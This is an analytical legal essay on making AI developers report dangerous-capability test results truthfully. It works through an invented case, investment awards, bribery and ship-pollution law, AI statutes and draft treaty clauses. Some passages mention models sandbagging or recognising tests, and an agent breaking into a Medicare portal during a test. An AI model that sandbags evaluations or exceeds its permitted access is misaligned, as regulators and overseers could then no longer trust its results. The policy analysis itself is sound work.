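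On 7 September 2026, Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and that he would urge companies to reduce it, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A week later he sent an open letter to states and AI developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He asked for independent verification of what AI systems can do, incident reporting and human rights due diligence, according to a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador.

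Independent verification would help State B more than another promise of honesty, because it would no longer have to take D's word. But the letter has no legal force, since the High Commissioner can advise governments and companies but can't make law for them. He seems to have chosen his words with this limit in mind. In the Turkish news report *BM Komiseri Türk'ten yapay zeka riskleriyle mücadele için acil ve anlamlı eylem*, the leading companies have a "responsibility" to reduce the risks, while the states that host them have a special "obligation" to demand responsible conduct and hold them to account. If the translation is faithful, Türk kept to the vocabulary of the Guiding Principles, in which states have duties and companies have responsibilities.

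### When a developer's report becomes a state's act

State B would have a stronger claim if D's false report counted as the conduct of State A. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on preventing transboundary harm, set out the rules of attribution. Under these rules, a company's conduct is normally not attributed to the state, even if the state owns the company. Three exceptions could matter here.

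**Public authority.** A state is responsible for what a company does when exercising public powers on the state's behalf. Suppose State A's law let D certify its own models for the regulator, much as American aviation law lets the regulator authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design. A false certificate would then be State A's act, even though D abused its powers by issuing it. State A could hardly complain that D had deceived it, since D was acting for State A. D submits an ordinary capability report as a regulated company, so this rule would not make the report State A's act.

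**Instructions or control.** If a State A official told D to report 1 in 10, State A is responsible for the false report. General influence over a company is not enough. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It still did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations that involved those abuses. State A could therefore be D's largest customer and own some of its shares without being responsible for what D reports.

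**Later adoption.** Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the original attack to Iran, but it treated the militants' conduct as Iran's once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Approval alone would not have been enough, because a state has to adopt the conduct as its own. State A does not adopt D's report by forwarding it as "information received from D". It comes much closer if it learns about the 6 in 10 and then publicly defends the lower figure.

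Just Security says that the acts of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This is true of agents that a private developer runs, but if State A's regulator used an agent to write its messages to State B, those messages would be attributable to State A, just as if an official had written them.

### A state that lies and a state that believes a lie

The message that State A's officials send to State B is State A's own act, regardless of how the law treats D's report. Whether State A was honest when it sent the message depends on the case.

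| What happened | Is D's false report State A's act? | Did State A lie to State B? |
|---|---|---|
| D deceives the regulator, which forwards the figure | No | No |
| The regulator suspects the figure but asks nothing | No | It may have been reckless |
| An official tells D to report 1 in 10 | Yes | Yes, if State A passes the figure on |
| D issues a false certificate under powers that State A gave it | Yes | Arguably, if D's knowledge counts as State A's |
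| State A learns the truth and repeats the figure as its own finding | Probably, from then on | Yes |

If State A believed D's report, it did not lie, but it may have been careless. Where the customary duty of due diligence applies, State A owes it to State B to check the report with reasonable care. It should ask how D ran its tests and have its own experts repeat some of the tests for the most dangerous abilities. If D forged its records, a careful regulator might miss the fraud without breaching the duty.

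State B should therefore decide early whether to accuse State A of lying or of poor supervision. To show that State A lied, it needs evidence of what officials knew or ignored. A complaint about poor supervision requires evidence of what a competent regulator would have done. That evidence is easier to find, but the complaint also depends on whether the duty covers software, which is unsettled.

### Whether company pledges bind

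At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detailed information, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments".

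The companies described these commitments as voluntary. Even if they were binding, they would do little for State B. Their wording does not make a foreign government a trusted actor, so D could send its detailed results to State A and reasonably say that it had kept its word.

The White House accord of September 2026 on internal controls and audits is no more legally binding. President Trump called it "morally binding", so his government probably did not think it had obtained a legal obligation.

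State B might try to rely on the *Nuclear Tests* judgment, under which a state can bind itself by a public statement, but that rule applies only to a speaker that can owe an international obligation. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on such declarations cover only states, and they identify heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as the people who can make them by virtue of their office. A chief executive can bind a company in national law but has no comparable power in international law. This difference can seem arbitrary, because governments also act on what developers announce.

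President Trump also signed the accord, and a president's public statement can bind the United States. But the companies made the promises about controls and audits, and Trump's description of the accord suggests that he did not intend a legal commitment.

The *El Espectador* columnist is more hopeful about such texts, arguing that states, companies and technical bodies provide the material from which custom forms when they keep repeating the same principles. The columnist also concedes that practice is far from uniform, as Washington's position shows. Company pledges are not state practice, so they could contribute to custom only indirectly, if governments began to demand them and to treat breaking them as a breach of law.

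### What contract and consumer law can add

State B can obtain a direct right to the truth by becoming D's customer. Suppose its health ministry buys D's model to look for weaknesses in hospital networks, and D warrants in the contract that it has disclosed all its dangerous-capability results. D then owes State B accurate disclosure, and State B can sue for breach. Even without a warranty, many legal systems let a buyer cancel a contract or claim damages if a false statement persuaded it to sign. However, this approach gives no contractual right to a government that buys nothing from D, and it depends on bargaining power. A large government may get its warranty, but a small one may have to accept D's standard terms, which will probably disclaim any such promise.

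Consumer law can make a voluntary promise risky to break. The US Federal Trade Commission has used a general ban on deceptive business practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A 2005 EU directive treats a company's failure to follow a code of conduct as misleading if the company advertises that the code binds it, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the failure is likely to affect what consumers buy. "We publish the results of every dangerous-capability test" could meet that standard, but "we are committed to transparency" almost certainly could not. These laws protect consumers and leave enforcement mostly to national authorities, so State B would benefit only if an authority chose to act.

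A company's voluntary public statements can also help to create a duty of care, even if the company did not intend this. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British mining group over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in England. It said that a parent company may be responsible to outsiders if it claims in published materials to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it does not do so. A court would have to go considerably further to apply this to a developer that claims to monitor misuse of its models worldwide.

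### Inceysa and the vehicle inspections

The examples so far rely on national law, but in investment arbitration, international tribunals have applied good faith to companies. In an investment treaty, states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and usually let an investor bring a claim before arbitrators. Many of these cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body.

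In 2000 El Salvador's environment ministry invited bids to run stations that would inspect vehicles and test their emissions. Inceysa, a Spanish company, took first place and signed a contract in November. It later complained that the ministry had given the work to other companies, and asked for about $51 million. El Salvador replied that Inceysa had won by fraud. In ICSID's *Inceysa Vallisoletana, S.L. v. Republic of El Salvador* (2006), the tribunal agreed, and its findings are remarkable:

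- The accounts in Inceysa's bid showed profits for 1997 to 1999. The accounts it had filed in Spain for the same years showed losses, and the supposed auditor had never been on Spain's official register.
- Inceysa claimed a "strategic partner" with 16 years of experience in inspecting vehicles. The company that it later named as this partner did not exist until four months after the bid, and its owner testified that it had no employees.
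- Inceysa had never carried out a vehicle inspection project. Until a few months before the bid, it had mainly sold women's underwear and shoes.
- A letter about the engineering credentials of Inceysa's sole administrator carried a false signature.
- Inceysa concealed its connection with ICASUR, the company that took second place.

The treaty between Spain and El Salvador protected investments made in accordance with the host state's law. The tribunal concluded that the two states had agreed to arbitrate only disputes about lawful investments, so it had to decide whether Inceysa's investment was lawful. Debevoise (2006), one of El Salvador's lawyers in the case, wrote in *Inceysa Vallisoletana S.L. v. Republic of El Salvador* that the ruling was the first believed to rest on such a clause.

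The treaty was part of Salvadoran law, and it required arbitrators to apply generally recognised principles of international law. The tribunal therefore applied the principle of good faith. In contracts, it took this to mean loyalty, truth and the "absence of deceit and artifice" in negotiating and carrying out an agreement. It found that Inceysa had violated that principle and, as a separate ground, that the company had tried to profit from its own wrong. The tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction, so Inceysa's claim failed without a ruling on whether El Salvador had broken the contract.

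### Plama and the missing consortium

Inceysa lied in documents, but the deception in the second case was mostly silence, which makes that case more useful for thinking about capability reports.

Bulgaria sold the Nova Plama oil refinery in 1996 on the condition that the buyer could not resell it within five years without the approval of the state's Privatization Agency. Two established companies, the Swiss trading house André and Norwegian Oil Trading, became interested in buying it. In August 1998 the agency agreed to its sale to "a company presented by" them. Both withdrew as investors that year. The buyer, the Cypriot company Plama Consortium Limited, ended up with a single owner, Jean-Christophe Vautrin, who had been involved in the negotiations and did not have significant money of his own.

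Nobody corrected the Bulgarian government's impression that the two companies were the investors. According to ICSID's *Plama Consortium Limited v. Republic of Bulgaria* (2008), Vautrin attended a meeting with ministers in September 1998 at which the Swiss ambassador vouched for André, although by Vautrin's own account André had already decided to withdraw. The agency gave its final consent in November. The refinery ran for a few months in 1999 and closed for good that December. Plama then claimed about $122 million from Bulgaria under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy.

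Vautrin testified that he had hidden his ownership for his personal security and had told some officials about the withdrawals, but the officials denied this. Plama argued that Bulgaria had never asked who its shareholders were, and that it had no obligation to volunteer the information. The tribunal rejected this argument because Plama had presented the investor as a consortium while that was true, and so had to tell Bulgaria when it stopped being true. Bulgaria had no reason to suspect the change and "no duty to ask". The tribunal was also persuaded that Bulgaria would have refused its consent if it had known, and said the concealment amounted to fraud.

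Unlike the treaty in *Inceysa*, the Energy Charter Treaty has no clause limiting its protection to lawful investments. The *Plama* tribunal reached much the same result by interpretation, because it understood that the treaty aimed to strengthen the rule of law. It found that Plama had violated Bulgarian contract law and the international principle of good faith. It said this principle includes an investor's obligation to give the host state "relevant and material information concerning the investor and the investment". The obligation is particularly important when the state needs the information to approve the investment.

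The tribunal accepted that a company may sometimes keep its shareholders secret, but Plama could not do so because the law required Bulgaria's approval, which depended on the investor's finances and technical ability.

This goes well beyond a ban on lying. Plama breached a duty to correct, much as D does in version four by leaving the March figure in place after the June test. The tribunal's general statement also covers a duty to volunteer facts, at least those that would matter to the state's decision.

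### How far the awards reach

Neither tribunal ordered a company to disclose anything to a regulator. Bulgaria and El Salvador used the deception as a defence, and the companies lost the right to claim under a treaty. Insurance works in a similar way. A customer who hides a heart condition may find that the policy is worthless, but the insurer usually can't go to court beforehand to force the customer to disclose it. According to Whitsitt (2008), the tribunal in *Plama Consortium Limited v. Republic of Bulgaria* made Plama bear all the costs of the arbitration and $7 million of Bulgaria's own costs. This money reimbursed Bulgaria for the litigation but did not compensate it for the lie.

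I think the awards are largely consistent with the ICJ's statement that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation, because in both cases good faith attached to an existing legal relationship. Inceysa was competing for a public contract under published rules, and Plama needed an approval required by Bulgarian law, which separately required good faith in negotiating contracts. The awards therefore support a duty of honesty in an approval procedure, but they provide little guidance on whether a company that has not asked a government for anything owes such a duty.

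An award binds only the parties to the case, but later tribunals may follow it if they find it persuasive, as the *Plama* tribunal did when it cited *Inceysa*. The weight of *Plama* is harder to judge, because the tribunal also examined Bulgaria's treatment of the refinery and concluded that Plama's claims would have failed anyway. No other panel reviewed the reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *Plama Consortium Limited v. Republic of Bulgaria* reported that Plama let the deadline for seeking annulment pass. Plama later applied for a revision of the award, but Charalampidou's *Plama Consortium Limited v Republic of Bulgaria* records that the proceedings ended in 2012 because nobody had paid the required advances.

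In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), another tribunal considered whether a state could use international law to make a claim against an investor, not just to defend itself. Argentina brought a counterclaim against a water company for failing to make investments that would have expanded access to water. The tribunal accepted that it could hear the claim and suggested that companies may have a direct duty not to violate human rights. But it found that international law did not oblige this company to provide water, and dismissed the counterclaim. A state seeking damages for a false capability report would have a similar problem, because it would need to identify an international rule requiring the company to report.

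### A data centre in State B

Suppose D wants to build a data centre in State B to run its new model. State B's law requires approval for large data centres, and officials must consider the risk to public networks before giving it. D tells them that the model succeeded in 1 of 10 simulated attacks. State B approves the project and D builds the centre. When State B discovers the 6 in 10 result, it withdraws the permit. D claims compensation under an investment treaty between State A and State B.

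D would probably lose. If the treaty protects only lawful investments and the lie broke State B's law, State B could rely on *Inceysa* to argue that the tribunal has no jurisdiction. If the treaty has no such limit, State B could rely on *Plama*. D might object that the figure describes a model and not "the investor and the investment". This objection is weak when the centre exists to run that model and the law makes network risk part of the decision. It would be much stronger if the law required officials to consider only electricity and water, because D could then argue that State B would have approved the project whatever the figure was.

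The weak second test would not help D either. Its report would be literally true, but the phrase "a company presented by" André and Norwegian Oil Trading was also arguably true when read literally, and the tribunal looked at what Bulgaria understood by it. If D said nothing and State B never asked, the result would depend on whether D should have realised that the figure mattered to the approval.

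The timing of the June test could help D. If the test took place while State B was still considering the application, D would have to correct its March figure, as Plama should have corrected the impression about its owners. If it took place after D had built the centre, the two awards would be less useful, because both concern deception in obtaining an investment. In *Hamester v. Ghana* (2010), another tribunal distinguished between illegality in making an investment and illegality in running one, and only the former affected its jurisdiction. This is a serious gap for AI, because D may run a dozen new models in the same building and could mislead State B about any of them after the original approval.

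D would also have a good answer if the model had sandbagged and D had honestly believed the lower figure as a result. Both tribunals based their decisions on deliberate deception, and in *Plama* a man knew the truth and chose to hide it.

State B's own care would matter less, though doing nothing would be unwise. Bulgaria had no duty to ask because it had no reason to be suspicious. State B has more reason to be suspicious, since researchers have published evidence that models can recognise tests and that scores depend heavily on the tools. But *Inceysa* suggests that a careless government can still win. The tribunal criticised Salvadoran officials' "naïve handling" of the bid, but the only consequence was that El Salvador had to pay its own lawyers.

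Even if State B won completely, it would get none of D's test records except any documents the tribunal ordered D to produce as evidence. State B would also need D to bring a claim first. In the original version of the invented case, the awards do not help State B, because D has not invested there or sought its approval, and the false figure reached State B only through State A.

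## How treaties and national laws can bind developers to report truthfully

A treaty could apply to Developer D indirectly, even if D has no dealings with State B, by requiring State A to make false capability reports an offence. State A's authorities would then punish D for false reports, and if State A failed to pass or enforce the law, State B could complain that State A had broken the treaty. States have used this method for decades against bribery and oil pollution.

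### False accounts and bribery

The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, binds more than 40 states. Its main purpose is to stop companies bribing foreign officials, but Article 8 also regulates their bookkeeping. Each party must prohibit companies subject to its accounting laws from keeping off-the-books accounts, recording expenses that never existed or using false documents in order to bribe foreign officials or hide the bribes. It must also provide "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, which can be civil, administrative or criminal. These duties fall on states, so a company that falsifies its books breaks national law, not the Convention.

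The negotiators cared about company accounts because a false entry is easier to prove than a bribe. Both sides want to keep a bribe secret, and it usually happens abroad, whereas a false entry stays in the company's own records. When the German engineering company Siemens settled a bribery case in the United States in 2008, the parent company pleaded guilty to accounting and internal-control offences, and American authorities collected $800 million. They had jurisdiction because Siemens had listed its shares in New York.

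Capability reports give prosecutors a similar advantage. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that D's model would have attacked a particular hospital, but they could much more easily show that D recorded 6 successes in its test log and reported 1.

The Convention works badly when a government doesn't want to punish one of its own companies. Under Article 5, national economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of the company must not influence an investigation. Yet in 2006 Britain dropped its inquiry into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, its largest defence company, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. The other parties could criticise Britain through OECD peer review, but they couldn't reopen the case.

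A different government then punished BAE for lying. In 2000 the company had assured the US Defense Department that it would set up a system to prevent bribery, but it did not do so properly. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in an American court to charges that included making false statements about that system, and paid $400 million. This is the closest precedent for what State B wants, because a foreign company was punished for a false assurance about its own safeguards. But BAE had given the assurance directly to the United States, and it had a large American business to protect.

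### Oil record books

The first annex of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships (1973 and 1978), requires most large ships to carry an oil record book. The crew must log each time it treats, transfers or discharges oily waste from the engine room. The officer in charge signs each entry, and the master signs each page. Officials in any port of a member state may read and copy the book.

The flag state, where the ship is registered, must punish violations wherever they occur. Some flag states have little contact with their ships and little interest in prosecuting them, so enforcement also depends on the states whose ports the ships visit. But the crew may have dumped the oil on the high seas, outside the port state's jurisdiction.

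American prosecutors avoid this difficulty by bringing charges over the false record. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), which concerned a foreign-flagged tanker, a federal appeals court held that the engineer's offence was failing to maintain an accurate record book while the ship was in an American port, so it did not matter where the crew had discharged the oil.

The best-known case of this kind involves Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival group. In December 2016, Princess was to plead guilty to seven felony charges and pay a $40 million criminal penalty (Reuters, 2016). Its ship the *Caribbean Princess* had been discharging oily waste illegally since 2005, a year after entering service, partly through what the crew called a "magic pipe".

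The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* describes how the crew hid one discharge. In August 2013 the ship released about 4,227 gallons (16,000 litres) some 23 miles off the English coast while the engineers ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment, so the digital record showed a lawful discharge. A newly hired engineer reported this to the British authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. Crew members lied to inspectors in England and again in New York that September, on orders from the ship's engineering officers.

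Investigators found illegal practices on five Princess ships, and none of the discharges appeared in the oil record books. The chief engineer had told his staff that it cost too much to unload the waste properly in port. The judge awarded $1 million to the engineer who had reported the discharge.

The engineers' use of clean seawater resembles version two of the invented case, in which D runs a deliberately weak test. The monitor correctly measured the water the engineers had chosen for it. A law on capability reports must therefore cover how a developer sets up its tests as well as the figures it reports.

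The $40 million penalty was a record for deliberate pollution from ships, but it was only about a quarter of one per cent of Carnival's 2016 revenue of about $16 billion. Carnival then broke the terms of the group's probation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*, it sent undisclosed teams to prepare ships for supposedly independent inspections. The judge told it to stop in December 2017, but it started a second undisclosed programme shortly afterwards. Carnival also admitted that staff had falsified training records on two ships. In the 2019 settlement it paid another $20 million and accepted penalties of up to $10 million a day if it missed deadlines for reorganising its compliance staff. A daily penalty would be a suitable sanction for an AI developer that is slow to correct a report, because the amount owed would grow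 with each day of delay.

A developer's foreign markets could serve the same role as ports under MARPOL. If D offers its model to customers in State B, State B can require a capability report as a condition and punish D for a false one, even if State A is unwilling to act. But if D keeps a model on its own computers in State A, only State A can readily regulate it, because the model never enters a foreign market. This gap is serious because the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so during an internal test.

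### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Two of its duties could support honest reporting. Article 8 requires each party to adopt measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", suited to the context and the risk. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including documenting the risks and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use. State B could reasonably argue that transparency is not adequate if a developer can lie to its regulator without being punished.

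However, the Convention does not mention false statements, specify what developers must report or require a penalty for deceiving a regulator. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that parties may implement the Convention through measures that are not legally binding, such as guidance. State A could therefore argue that a voluntary code for developers is enough. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, but it would support State A's argument.

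The treaty is also weaker for companies than for governments. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that the text does not cover public and private actors equally.

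The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead.

The treaty also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

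If D had not released the model, its test on a simulated network would probably fall under the research exclusion, but a test in which the model escaped and attacked a real hospital probably would not. Despite the exclusion, Article 25 requires parties to share relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including effects that appear in research. This is the closest the Convention comes to giving State B a right to D's results, but parties need only share "as appropriate".

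None of these obligations is in force. By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and will take effect more than three months after it has them. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

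Signing still has some legal effect under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, and it improves a government's reputation while requiring little of it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that the AI Convention is "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly signals what governments support.

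### Laws that already reach developers

National and regional laws impose stricter duties. The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk", generally the most capable models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request a developer's test documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answer is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and demand the access it needs to do so. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers that don't comply.

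California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, by a similar revenue test |
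| What counts as false | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a request | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Materially false or misleading statements, broadly as in California |
| State of mind | Intent or negligence | No breach if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable | Broadly as in California |
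| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they place a model on the EU market | Covered if they have a sufficient connection to California | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |

Illinois takes another approach in SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can compare D's report with its test logs before anyone suspects a lie, a check that a ban on false statements doesn't provide by itself. But Carnival's undisclosed teams show that a company can manipulate an audit, so Illinois will need penalties for misleading the auditor as well as the public.

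The difference in penalties is enormous for a large company. If D has an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is

$$0.03 \times €20\text{ billion} = €600\text{ million}$$

or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which D would earn in roughly half an hour. If a euro and a dollar were worth the same, D would have to commit 600 violations in California to face the same total. New York's higher maximum of $3 million would not change this much.

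Suppose that the false report lets D release its model early and earn an extra €200 million. If the fine is €600 million, lying loses D money on average when the probability $p$ of being caught and fined is more than one in three, since then $p \times 600 > 200$. In California, a single fine would not make the lie unprofitable even if D were certain to be caught. This comparison leaves out lawsuits and damage to D's reputation, which could cost more than either fine. It also assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum, although the Act requires it to consider how serious the breach was and to keep the fine proportionate.

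### How the laws would treat the invented case

The EU rule covers more of the ways D might mislead its regulator. In version one, D's false figure counts as incorrect information. In version two, D reports a true figure from a weak test and leaves out the first test, so its answer is incomplete and misleading. Refusing to answer a request is a separate breach. If D leaves the March figure in place after the June test, it probably breaches its duty to keep its documentation up to date, which Article 101 also covers.

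California's law defines a false statement well, but it applies only to statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, and a cyberattack generally counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs D's model against one hospital, D could argue that its false figure wasn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

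Both conditions of the good-faith defence matter when a model has sandbagged. The developer may sincerely believe the low figure, but the defence would probably fail if the developer knew that the model had recognised the test and didn't disclose this. The EU reaches a similar result by punishing negligence, so both laws cover careless mistakes as well as dishonesty. This is acceptable for a civil fine, but it would be harsh if the penalty were prison.

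In a September 2026 explainer, CNA found no broad US federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but this rule does little for a foreign hospital and doesn't apply to private companies. A general federal statute does make it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government. D would generally commit this crime by sending a federal agency the 1 in 10 figure, even in a voluntary report, but not by sending nothing. The statute also protects only the US government, so it would not cover a lie told directly to State B.

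State B benefits from these laws mainly by reading what developers disclose, but most of what the European Commission receives is confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that protects its confidentiality. State B should try to negotiate such an agreement. A treaty could also require the Commission to share the information, which Article 78 does not.

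### Voluntary reporting and the September call

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The OECD added a reporting framework in 2025. Developers answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The OECD framework makes companies easier to compare, but it is voluntary and relies on the developers' own accounts. A developer can describe a thorough testing programme without giving any test results. A covered developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in its OECD report could still break California law, because the state's ban on such statements is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires.

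In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

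The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also specifies no consequences for a developer that gives evaluators false information. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the call a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Without the United States and China, the call lacks the support of the governments best placed to regulate the leading developers.

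The French-led declaration of November, also called the Paris Call, is somewhat closer to the indirect method. Its signatories promised compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, but not Japan, which Global News counted among the endorsers.

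The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version leaves out verification. The difference may be an editing mistake, and it has no legal effect because the text is non-binding. In a treaty, the same difference could decide whether a state had to check what its developers reported, which is one reason treaties designate an authentic text.

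### What a treaty would need to say

A treaty could combine the best parts of these laws. In plain words, its main clauses might read as follows:

1. Each party makes it an offence for a developer to give a regulator a capability report that the developer knows is false or misleading, or to give one without caring whether it is true. A report is misleading if it leaves out results or test conditions that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion.
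2. A developer that learns that an earlier report has become misleading must correct it within 14 days.
3. Each party requires developers to test their most capable models for listed dangerous abilities with reasonable care, both before release and before extensive internal use. Developers report the results within 30 days, whatever they are.
4. Developers keep a record of every test run for five years, including the model version, tools, time allowed, safeguards and outcome. Falsifying or destroying the record is a separate offence.
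5. A developer may leave a trade secret or an attack method out of a report if it states what kind of information is missing and why. It keeps the full version for the regulator and may not put a misleading figure in its place.
6. A party may punish a developer that trains models in its territory or offers them there. It applies the same rules to foreign and domestic developers, and the parties agree on which of them will prosecute when several could.
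7. The maximum fine is at least 3% of worldwide turnover, with a further penalty for each day that a developer fails to correct a report.
8. Each party forwards the reports it receives to the other parties within 30 days, along with any serious doubts its own experts have. It may withhold sensitive details only if it states that it has done so.
9. Economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of the developer do not influence a decision to investigate or prosecute.

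Together, the first three clauses cover the four duties of honesty. D would break the first clause by reporting a false figure in version one, and by hiding the first test in version two. It would break the second by leaving the March figure in place after June, and the third by testing its model and reporting nothing. Under the third clause, D also could not avoid a bad result by refusing to test.

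The fourth clause would work like the oil record book requirement for ships. A prosecutor could charge D for a false record without proving that anyone had used the model to cause harm. The fifth clause borrows from California law, which lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security but requires them to explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years.

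If D deceived State A, State A would not be at fault under the eighth clause for forwarding the false figure, provided it had no serious doubts about it. The first clause would then require State A to prosecute D when the lie was discovered. State B would have a claim against State A if State A failed to pass the necessary law, hid its experts' doubts or protected D from prosecution. If D offered its model in State B, State B could also prosecute D.

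The clauses are designed to exclude careless reports from the main offence. A developer that tests badly but reports honestly would break the third clause, for which states could set a lower penalty. The drafters would also have to list the dangerous abilities in an annex that the parties can update quickly, because a list from 2026 may be out of date before enough states ratify the treaty.

### Sovereignty

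Portfolio suggests that ratification of the Council of Europe's convention has been slow partly because governments may not want other states to influence how they regulate an industry that matters to their economies and security. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor its implementation, which could gradually limit what governments can do at home. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

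Under the indirect method, the treaty would require State A only to make lying to the regulator punishable. State A could write its own statute, choose its own regulator and use its own courts, and it would not have to adopt State B's limits on what models may do. Most governments already punish companies for lying to tax authorities or financial regulators, so the basic idea is familiar.

The harder disputes would concern foreign prosecutions and national security. A developer's home state may object if another state fines the developer a percentage of its worldwide turnover, although the EU has already given itself that power. The home state will also want to exempt its military and intelligence work. If the treaty exempted defence completely, as the Council of Europe's convention does, the state could remove almost any alarming model from the treaty by giving it a military purpose. A narrower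 clause could let the state withhold a military result but still forbid it to send a false one. Some governments would refuse even this, because they can benefit from false information about their abilities.

### Competition

An honest developer may lose business to a less honest one. If D reports that its model is good at attacking networks, State A may delay the release, while a rival in a country outside the treaty reports nothing and sells its model immediately. Portfolio notes that governments are especially cautious about new obligations when competitors are not accepting similar ones at the same pace.

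The history of bribery law suggests that the disadvantage a national law creates for a country's own companies can be an argument for a treaty. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, and American companies complained for years that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. The US government then pressed other governments to adopt the same rule, which led to the OECD's anti-bribery convention.

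MARPOL also limits the advantage of staying outside the treaty. Its members must not treat ships from non-member states more favourably than those of members, so a ship can't escape inspection in their ports by registering in a non-member state. The sixth clause above would similarly apply to a foreign developer whose own government had refused to join. Its effect would depend on the size of the market. Few developers would leave the EU to avoid a reporting duty, but one might well stop selling in State B if the market there were small.

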